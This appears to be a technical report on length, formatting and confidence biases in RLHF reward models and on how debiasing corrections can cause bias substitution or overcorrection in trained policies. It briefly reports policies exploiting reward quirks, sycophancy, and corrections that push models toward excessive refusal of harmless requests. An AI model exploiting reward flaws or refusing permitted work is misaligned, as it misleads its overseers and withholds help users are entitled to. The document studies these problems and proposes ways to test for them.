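| True quality | Other nuisance attributes stay the same | Another nuisance attribute changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
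| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The same method can also produce different outcomes depending on the audit data used to build it. In a simulation, Lamparth and colleagues changed only the average value of one attribute in the audit data, and the outcome changed from harmful substitution to contaminated success. A length correction built from human votes may therefore have a different effect from one built from a language model's votes.

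The right-hand column counts changes in either direction, so it is broader than the name "substitution" suggests. A correction that reduced flattery along with length, without lowering quality, would count as neutral bias substitution. But the table ignores shifts towards any attribute that carries some real information about quality, so it can miss cases in which the policy exploits such an attribute.

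### Why a fixed test set cannot tell these outcomes apart

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from the audit distribution alone can reliably distinguish a successful mitigation from a contaminated success, a substitution or an overcorrection.

Suppose an answer's true quality is its accuracy, and a reward model adds up length, confidence and accuracy with equal weight. A developer uses a fixed test set to measure the weight on length, then subtracts length's contribution from the reward, leaving confidence plus accuracy. The correction looks perfect on the test set because the reward no longer depends on length and its other weights are unchanged.

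The policy then trains on the corrected reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from its starting version. What changes depends on which attributes went together in the starting model's answers. If its longer answers were usually less confident, rewarding length also held confidence down, and removing that reward lets confidence rise. When the attributes follow a normal distribution, with each measured in standard deviations, the change is:

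change in attribute = −(its correlation with length in the starting model's answers) / β

Here β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With β = 1, four starting models give four different outcomes:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
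| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test set, the true quality of each test answer, the original reward and the corrected reward are the same in every row, so any score calculated from them must be too. The rows differ only in how the starting model writes, so more test pairs or a perfect judge of the test answers wouldn't help tell the rows apart.

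In the published proof, length and the second nuisance attribute are positively correlated, so the correction lowers the second attribute. This still counts as substitution under the definition. The argument works the same way when the correlation is negative, as in the table above, but the second attribute then rises, which is more worrying.

The theorem shows only that a good score on a fixed test set is compatible with all four outcomes. It doesn't show that every mitigation fails, since the first row is a success and the proof doesn't establish how often each row occurs in practice.

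Such scores can still be useful predictors despite the theorem. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen, Lou and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the results of using the reward models was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The theorem also assumes that the test answers don't come from the starting model. If they do, and β is known, a developer can reweight them to predict what the trained policy will write, but this works poorly when training leads to answers the starting model rarely produces.

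Test sets that check only which answer scores higher also miss changes in the scale of the scores. Halving every score leaves every ranking unchanged, but it has the same effect on the policy as doubling β, because the reward becomes smaller relative to the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Removing a bias usually changes the spread of the scores, so the policy can change for this reason alone.

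### A length penalty that made a model less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues also trained real policies, starting from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model. For each prompt, the policy generated four answers, which a recent Skywork reward model scored. They used length penalties of λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each, making 12 runs of 600 steps.

They then tested the policies on TriviaQA, where the model answers factual questions in its own words, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. On TriviaQA, the model also gave the probability that its answer was right.

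| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

Answers became shorter, as intended, and MMLU accuracy did not change significantly, but TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points between λ = 0 and λ = 8. Stated confidence also became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with its score falling from 0.72 to 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Neither decline occurred at λ = 0, so the penalty caused them, not the training in general. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed both.

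The loss of accuracy is better established than the explanation for it. Lamparth and colleagues attribute it to what they call harmful bias substitution, in which confidence takes the place of length. That is plausible, because hedges take up words and other studies have found that reward models give higher scores to confident answers. But the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points mostly because accuracy fell. Confidence rose by only 4 points. The researchers did not directly test whether the reward for confidence had increased on the policy's own answers, and they did not count refusals.

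The penalty may also have been stronger than the bias it was meant to remove. Without a penalty, training added only 12 tokens to the average answer, perhaps partly because the researchers capped answers at 256 tokens during training. At λ = 4, answers returned to roughly their original length, and the loss of accuracy was small enough to be due to chance. Accuracy clearly fell at λ = 8, when answers were 11% shorter than before training, but the size of the loss is uncertain because the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 29% to 52%. The experiment used only one policy model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

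Other attributes may change in other setups. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right, did not change significantly in this experiment. Lamparth and colleagues also describe earlier work by Miao and colleagues, who applied the same kind of penalty to three larger models. Quality still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive refusal. This evidence consists of examples, with no measured comparison to training without the penalty.

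### Testing two corrections on new answers

Calibration can also fail because it estimates the effect of length across all prompts, while a policy chooses between answers to the same prompt. Suppose that scores rise by 0.5 for every 100 words across the dataset, but by only 0.2 among answers to the same prompt. Subtracting 0.5 per 100 words removes the length bias across the dataset, but scores for answers to the same prompt now fall by 0.3 for every 100 words, so the reward favors short answers when the policy chooses between them.

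Lamparth and colleagues used five reward models to test calibration and the method that removes a length direction. A small language model generated 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts, and each reward model scored them before and after correction. The table shows the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt, and how often the top-scoring answer after correction beat the original one in length-controlled comparisons.

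| Reward model | Original correlation | After calibration | After removing direction | Wins with calibration | Wins with direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| RewardBench 2 Llama 8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.07 | −0.14 | 0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
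| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.09 | −0.23 | 0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Across all prompts, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.32 to 0.04, but within prompts it reversed the correlation's sign for all three Skywork models. Removing the length direction brought every within-prompt correlation closer to zero and improved the picks for four of the five reward models. But even a within-prompt correlation of zero doesn't guarantee better answers. Removing the length direction did worst on the RewardBench 2 model, where the correlation ended up almost exactly zero and the corrected picks won only 46.2% of the time.

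Most of these win rates are close to 50%, so the practical differences are small. The comparison may also favor the second method, which three of the same researchers helped develop. They ran calibration at one fixed strength for every reward model, although its developers let users choose the strength and found that a higher value worked best on RewardBench. On math problems, calibration lowered the RewardBench 2 model's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9% but changed the other four models' accuracy by less than a percentage point.

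### What 30 published works measured

None of the 30 works in the survey reported enough evidence to certify a successful mitigation. They fall into three groups:

- **Five had a setting in which quality fell.** For two of them, calibration and the removal of a length direction, the evidence comes from the new tests of Lamparth and colleagues. The same methods also improved results in other settings.
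- **Twelve improved the policy's answers but did not track enough other attributes.** This group includes ODIN, the response-conditioned model, causal rubrics and the method of Kim and colleagues. Their gains may be genuine successes, or they may hide a change that the chosen quality measure missed.
- **Thirteen did not isolate or measure the effect on a policy's quality.** Some reported only how well the reward model did on fixed pairs.

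The survey therefore provides more evidence of missing measurements than of failed methods. None of the surveyed work measured the policy's confidence, though a few papers took some of the relevant measurements. The causal rubrics paper, for example, reported both answer length and refusals.

In September 2026, Wang, Donoway and Murfet published a method that gives some training pairs more weight than others. The accuracy of a reward model trained this way fell by 44 points on one set of safety examples, because the method had reduced the weight of pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal. The reward model may therefore favor short refusals of harmless requests. Wang and colleagues did not train a policy on it, so it isn't known whether a policy would learn to refuse more.

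### Tests for a debiasing method

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing what a policy does with the corrected reward, and give four main requirements.

1. Use the original and corrected rewards in best-of-N selection or a short training run, and compare the quality of the resulting answers. The judge of quality should not share the reward model's criteria, or it may reward the same mistakes.
2. Measure attributes that the correction did not target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. In 14,375 answers to people who had described a personal conflict in which others judged them to be at fault, the answers that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A length penalty might therefore encourage such answers, although this is only a correlation.
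3. Report the spread of the reward model's scores before and after the correction, so that readers can tell whether the policy changed because the scores became larger or smaller.
4. Repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families, because the same correction can help one and harm another.

If quality falls, the developer should also try weaker versions of the correction. For example, if removing all of the estimated length effect makes answers worse but removing half makes them better, the developer can keep the half correction. If every strength makes answers worse, the correction is probably removing something that raters had good reason to value.

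These tests need enough data to detect modest harm. In the Llama experiment, TriviaQA accuracy fell from 56% to 52% at λ = 4. Detecting a drop of that size with 80% probability takes about 2,400 independent questions for each policy, but the researchers used only 1,000. Adding questions doesn't remove the need for more training runs, because one seed may do much better than another. Even a large study can rule out substitution only among the attributes it measures, so a developer who tracks only length, confidence and sycophancy could still miss a rise in refusals.

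## Elicitation or training: what the comparisons show

Controlling length during elicitation makes every vote more expensive, while correcting for it in training mostly takes computing time. Developers would have good reason to choose the cheaper training correction if it worked as well. Testing that would require trying both methods on the same prompts with human raters, and no published experiment seems to have done so. The existing comparisons each answer part of the question.

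### Four arms on one budget

A fair comparison needs two collections of votes on the same prompts. In one, raters see ordinary pairs, and in the other they see pairs matched in length and layout. The researcher assigns raters to the collections at random, then trains on each collection twice, with and without a correction for length:

| | Ordinary training | Corrected training |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on ordinary pairs | Neither control | Training only |
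| Votes on matched pairs | Elicitation only | Both |

Every arm should start from the same model and have the same budget, even if that budget buys fewer votes in some arms. Suppose a matched pair costs 1.5 times as much as an ordinary one, because someone has to rewrite an answer and check its facts. A budget for 6,000 ordinary votes then pays for 4,000 matched ones. Giving both collections 6,000 votes would hide this added expense, which is the main drawback of elicitation control.

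No single test is fair to all four arms, so the researcher needs several:

- **New matched pairs** show whether a reward model recognizes quality when length can't help. They favor the arms that trained on similar pairs.
- **Ordinary pairs** show how well it predicts everyday votes. Those votes include the raters' taste for length, so this test favors the arm with no control.
- **Prompts that call for length**, such as requests for a detailed explanation, reveal overcorrection. The researcher has to pick them by reading the prompts, before anyone votes.
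- **The trained policy's answers** need checks for accuracy, confidence, sycophancy and refusals, because of the risk of bias substitution.

Distinguishing 65% accuracy from 70% with 80% power takes about 1,400 independent test pairs per arm, or fewer if all arms use the same pairs. Testing whether the two controls together achieve more than the sum of their separate effects takes about twice as many, even if that extra effect is also 5 points.

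*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) has the closest design with human raters. The study randomly assigned people to different kinds of training in how to judge, then learned a separate reward function from each group's votes. When a participant was excluded for inattention, a replacement judged the same pairs, which kept the groups comparable. But the participants compared paths through a simple grid world, and the study had no nuisance attribute.

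Two other projects each cover part of the design. *AIR* (2025) varies the scoring method, the prompts and the answer pairs, first separately and then together, but language models did the scoring. *BA-DPO* (2026) presents a training correction for length and formatting and tests it on 30,847 human judgments, all collected the same way. In 58.7% of those judgments, one answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, and the longer one won 2.7 times as often as it lost. Keeping only the pairs closer in length than that would mean discarding more than half of the judgments.

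### Human votes on padded answers

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compares what people and reward models prefer when one feature of a response changes: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o produced 100 pairs by double rewriting. Three people judged each pair and the majority decided, except that the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions were technical. Four reward models scored the same pairs.

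The presence of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of the length pairs, while the reward models preferred it in 60.1%. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. But when the pairs differed in their use of lists, the reward models chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time and people chose it about as often, so people's average of −0.12 combines a liking for lists with a dislike of padding and jargon.

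The researchers then tried to correct the reward models with more training data. They took existing pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and kept the original winner without collecting votes on the new pairs. They fine-tuned the models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature.

Miscalibration, the share of pairs on which a reward model disagreed with the human majority, fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. The results by feature are less even:

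| Feature | Change in how often models chose it (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon. After the correction, the reward models chose longer answers less often, but their agreement with people on individual pairs barely improved. Even if people and a model each choose the longer answer in 34 of 100 pairs, they will disagree on about 45 pairs if their choices are unrelated. A developer who checks only how often the models choose longer answers would count the correction as a success.

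Average scores on RewardBench barely changed, so the correction did little harm to the reward models overall. The researchers did not train a policy on these reward models.

### Do clean votes produce an unbiased reward model?

People disliked the padding, but the reward models rewarded it. This doesn't show that clean votes are not enough, because the reward models never trained on those votes. They were trained on Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, a public collection of ordinary pairs whose labels already favored list structure and jargon. In a sample of 2,500 of its pairs, when only one answer had list structure, that answer won 65.5% of the time. When only one answer had jargon, it won 54.4% of the time.

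Length makes a better test, because the training labels did not favor it. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, used the same collection and found that the winning texts averaged 623 tokens and the losing ones 707. A reward model trained on it still gave longer answers higher scores on a separate benchmark, with a correlation of 0.533 between length and score. They then added a small network to predict which answer was longer from the reward model's internal representations, and trained the reward model to make that prediction difficult. This lowered the correlation only to 0.468.

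Li, Cheng and colleagues argue that the standard training objective led the reward model to learn a "longer is better" rule that the data did not contain. But the averages don't establish that the data lacked this rule. If the winner is 50 tokens longer in nine pairs out of ten and 1,300 tokens shorter in the tenth, winners are 85 tokens shorter on average, almost exactly the gap in this collection. Yet a model that always picks the longer answer would be right 90% of the time. The longer answers in the benchmark may also have been better. And the reward model started from a version of Llama that had already been through preference training, so it could already have favored longer answers.

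In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) deleted every pair containing bold type or lists from a training set, then tested the resulting reward model on answers that were identical except for formatting. It scored the bold version higher in 57.5% of pairs and the list version higher in 51.0%. With 200 test pairs for each, the first figure is barely outside the range expected by chance. But when they trained Llama-3-8B with this nearly neutral reward model, Llama's answers contained more bold type and more lists than before.

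That is the best evidence so far that removing an attribute from the training pairs may not keep it out of the policy. But the labels came from GPT-4, and the formatting may have increased because fuller answers tend to have more of it. None of these researchers trained a reward model on human votes about matched pairs, so they have not tested whether such votes are enough.

### How a few biased pairs teach a strong preference

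Zhang and colleagues also compared winning and losing answers in about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, and in comparisons that GPT-4 judged for AlpacaEval:

| Feature | Human winners | Human losers | GPT-4 winners | GPT-4 losers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains bold type | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| Contains a list | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Contains an exclamation mark | 18.5% | 15.8% | 23.3% | 21.8% |
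| Average words | 192 | 160 | 325 | 239 |

People favored the same features as GPT-4 did, but their preference for bold type and lists was weaker. These figures are unadjusted, so people may favor lists partly because answers that contain them tend to be longer. Bold type probably has more of an effect of its own. Zilinskas and colleagues found that it was one of the two most stable correlates of winning in French arena votes, in a model that also included length, other formatting and vocabulary.

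To see how much biased data it takes to create a preference, Zhang and colleagues started from the training set without formatted pairs. They added a few pairs in which a formatted answer beat the same answer without its formatting, and measured how often the new reward model preferred formatting:

| Biased pairs added | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
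| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The smallest addition, at most about 100 pairs, raised the preference for lists by 20 points. The experiment was close to a worst case because the formatted answer won in every added pair, only formatting could explain why it won, and no other pair in the data contradicted this pattern. Ordinary votes are noisier, and formatted answers sometimes lose.

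But a set of matched pairs can come close to those conditions. If a researcher matches 10,000 pairs but misses bold type in 70 of them, and raters reliably prefer the bold answer, the reward model trains on the same proportion of biased examples, with few others to counteract them. Checking the finished pairs is therefore especially important when the votes will train a model.

How the policy is trained also affects the outcome. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary DPO, which trained once on about 60,000 prompts, with a version that repeatedly generated new answers and had the reward model rank them. After its first 20,000 prompts, the repeated version used about as much formatting as ordinary DPO after all 60,000, and later rounds increased it further. A four-arm study with only one-off training could therefore underestimate how far a small remaining bias will spread.

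### Changing the data against changing the reward model

Two studies compare a change to the data with a two-headed reward model like ODIN. Neither changed how people voted.

Zhang and colleagues compared their deletion method with two heads, measuring general accuracy on RewardBench after removing test pairs that formatting might have influenced. The last column averages its four categories:

| Training | Bold version wins | List version wins | General accuracy |
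|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 89.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 78.4% |
| Two heads | 50.5% | 53.0% | 85.7% |

Both methods removed nearly all of the preference for formatting, but deletion lowered accuracy by 6 points, probably in large part because it discarded 57% of the training pairs. Controlling formatting during elicitation would mean collecting matched pairs instead of discarding pairs, so this result is evidence against deletion rather than elicitation control.

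Rare features caused a problem for the two-headed method. Few answers contain bold type, so the correlation between bold type and reward was unstable from one training batch to the next. In an early version that corrected for bold type alone, accuracy on chat questions fell from 98.3% to 84.2%. Grouping the pairs by whether they contained bold type raised it to 98.0%.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, ran a similar comparison for length, using human votes from WebGPT, a set of answers to open-ended questions. One reward model was trained on data balanced so that longer and shorter answers won equally often at each size of length gap. A second had two heads. A third, their own adaptive method, also had a component that set how much length should count based on the prompt.

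They report error rates separately for pairs that the longer answer won and pairs that the shorter answer won. The table converts these to accuracy, and the last column shows what each reward model would score if both kinds of pair were equally common:

| Reward model | All votes | Longer answer won | Shorter answer won | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 80.6% | 35.8% | 58.2% |
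| Balanced data | 59.1% | 55.7% | 62.8% | 59.2% |
| Two heads | 57.9% | 54.9% | 61.0% | 57.9% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 61.5% |

Balancing and two heads both did much worse than the ordinary reward model on pairs where people preferred the longer answer. Bu and colleagues call these pairs "length-sensitive" and conclude that both methods suppress a legitimate preference. But they classified the pairs by which answer won rather than by what the prompt requested. Any reward model that stops favoring length will lose accuracy on pairs that the longer answer won and gain it on the rest, whether or not the raters had good reasons for their choices.

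Overall accuracy has the same weakness. The ordinary model's error rates imply that the longer answer won about 59% of the votes, so a rule that always picked the longer answer would do as well as balancing and slightly better than the two-head method. In an equal mix of votes for longer and shorter answers, the ordinary model loses its lead over balancing, and the adaptive method still comes first. With the two other base models that Bu and colleagues tried, however, the adaptive method's accuracy on all votes was slightly below the ordinary model's.

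The risk of balancing is clearer in the policies. Before training on a reward model, the policy's answers averaged 198 tokens. Training with the ordinary reward model raised the average to 261, using the two-headed reward model raised it to 206, and balancing the data lowered it to 125. Against the policy trained with the ordinary reward model, the balanced policy won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%, while the two-headed one won 28% and lost 31%. GPT-4o judged these comparisons, and its bias toward longer answers may have exaggerated the losses. Still, balancing the data cut answers by more than a third from their starting length, which looks like overcorrection.

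### Giving raters more information

Raters may rely less on length if they can check the facts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of collecting human judgments. The same annotators used all three methods on different but similar sets of pairs, and the researchers trained a reward model on each set of judgments. The starting model averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks.

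| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a strict checking procedure | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before this experiment, reward models trained on the three sets of pairs had differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 could therefore come from differences between the sets. The gain of 3.2 is too large for that, which shows that elicitation can affect what a reward model learns.

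This test used better-informed raters but did not hold length or formatting fixed, so its connection to nuisance attributes is indirect. Hosking and colleagues suggested that raters use surface features to save effort. If so, these annotators had less reason to use them, because the procedure required them to search for facts and have code run.

The finished reward models resist style bias well. On a benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong answers, the main 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.5% in the hardest condition, compared with 49.3% for its predecessor of the same size. It was trained with only the standard Bradley-Terry loss, without any correction for style. But it was also trained on 26 million pairs, most of them without human labels, so the gain can't be attributed to the checking procedure alone.

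### How many votes matching costs

When matching removes an advantage that came with length, the remaining preference is weaker and takes more votes to detect. The approximate number of independent votes needed to tell a win rate p from an even split, with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, is:

n = (0.98 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

The legal documents in JudgmentBench provide two realistic win rates. The excellent documents won 70.3% of comparisons when they were longer, and would win an estimated 57.0% at equal length. The formula gives 45 votes for 70.3%, or about 50 with an exact test, and about 400 votes for 57.0%. At the lawyers' median of 1.9 minutes per comparison, 45 to 50 votes would take about an hour and a half, and 400 would take nearly thirteen hours.

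The eightfold difference overstates the case against matching, because the two vote counts are for different questions. Fifty votes show that lawyers prefer the longer, better document, but even 350 more of the same kind wouldn't show that they recognize its quality.

Correcting for length afterwards also takes more votes. If the differences in quality and length have a correlation of r, estimating the effect of quality separately takes about 1 / (1 − r²) times as many votes as it would if they were uncorrelated. That is 1.6 times as many at a correlation of 0.6, and 5.3 times as many at 0.9. Matching is therefore most worthwhile where better answers are nearly always longer, and hard to justify by the votes it saves where quality and length are only loosely related.

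### The case for controlling votes

A correction in training can only use information that the votes contain. If raters chose by style and never considered the content, removing the effect of style leaves nothing to learn from. *A Shortcut Audit of Emotion-Description Preference Evaluation* (2026) found almost no signal in one set of human preferences after removing the effect of style. In that case, only new votes would help. The results of Liu and colleagues point the same way, since adjusting the loss cannot supply a fact that the rater never checked.

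The main objection to training on matched pairs is that they don't teach a reward model how to treat length. Suppose the model scores an answer as quality plus b for each word. When both answers have 200 words, the length terms cancel, so the Bradley-Terry loss is the same whether b is 0 or 0.004. Matched pairs therefore don't teach a length bias, but they can't remove one the reward model already has. The value of b will matter a great deal later, when the policy writes answers of different lengths.

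### The case for correcting training

Training corrections work on existing votes, which are often all a developer has, and they can also cover new answers. If a developer finds the policy overusing bold type, they can change the reward within days without recruiting raters again. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, a reward model with two heads kept the accuracy that was lost with deletion.

However, a correction requires someone to decide how much of an attribute's effect is bias, and ordinary votes aren't enough to determine that. Bu and colleagues' comparison shows that even the result is hard to judge when the test votes have the same bias as the training votes. The policy can also change in ways the correction didn't target, and Lamparth and colleagues found no published method with enough evidence to rule that out.

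### The case for doing both

Matched pairs can teach content, while ties teach the reward model to ignore style. A tie here is a pair of answers with the same content but different styles, so neither deserves to win. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Selective Tie Learning* why more ordinary votes don't help. A model can learn a nuisance attribute because it predicts the winner directly or because it correlates with something that does. Both correlations come from how the pairs were produced, so collecting more pairs doesn't remove them. Ties break both because the two answers have the same content and a coin toss decides which one is labeled the winner.

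The researchers tested ties on a small Llama model with invented biases. In one task, the safer of two answers was always the correct choice, and it usually had more emojis than the other answer in training but fewer in the test. Each tie paired a safe answer with a copy that had no emojis. With 500 ties chosen at random, the model picked the safer answer 59.3% of the time. When the researchers chose the 500 ties on which the model's preference had been strongest, accuracy rose to 68.4%. In a second task, about choosing hotels, the same change raised accuracy from 74.6% to 92.1%.

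Moya and colleagues see changes to the data and to the training objective as complementary. Combining the two is the most sensible plan on current evidence for a developer who can afford new votes, although the support comes from theory and controlled tasks rather than from the four-arm experiment. Raters would judge matched pairs and confirm that a sample of the ties really are ties. Some pairs should also differ in length on prompts that call for detail or brevity, so that the reward model learns when length matters.

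Using both controlled votes and a reward correction can correct for length twice. Suppose ordinary votes favor length by 0.004 in log-odds per word, and a developer builds a correction that subtracts that amount. If the developer applies it to a reward model that learned from controlled votes and has no length bias, it creates a penalty of 0.004 per word. An answer with two more useful facts and 100 more words should be 0.6 ahead, enough to win 65% of the time. After the correction it is only 0.2 ahead and wins 55% of the time, and at 150 extra words it has no advantage. The developer should therefore train on the controlled votes first, measure the remaining length effect using padded and unpadded versions of the same answers, and correct only for that.
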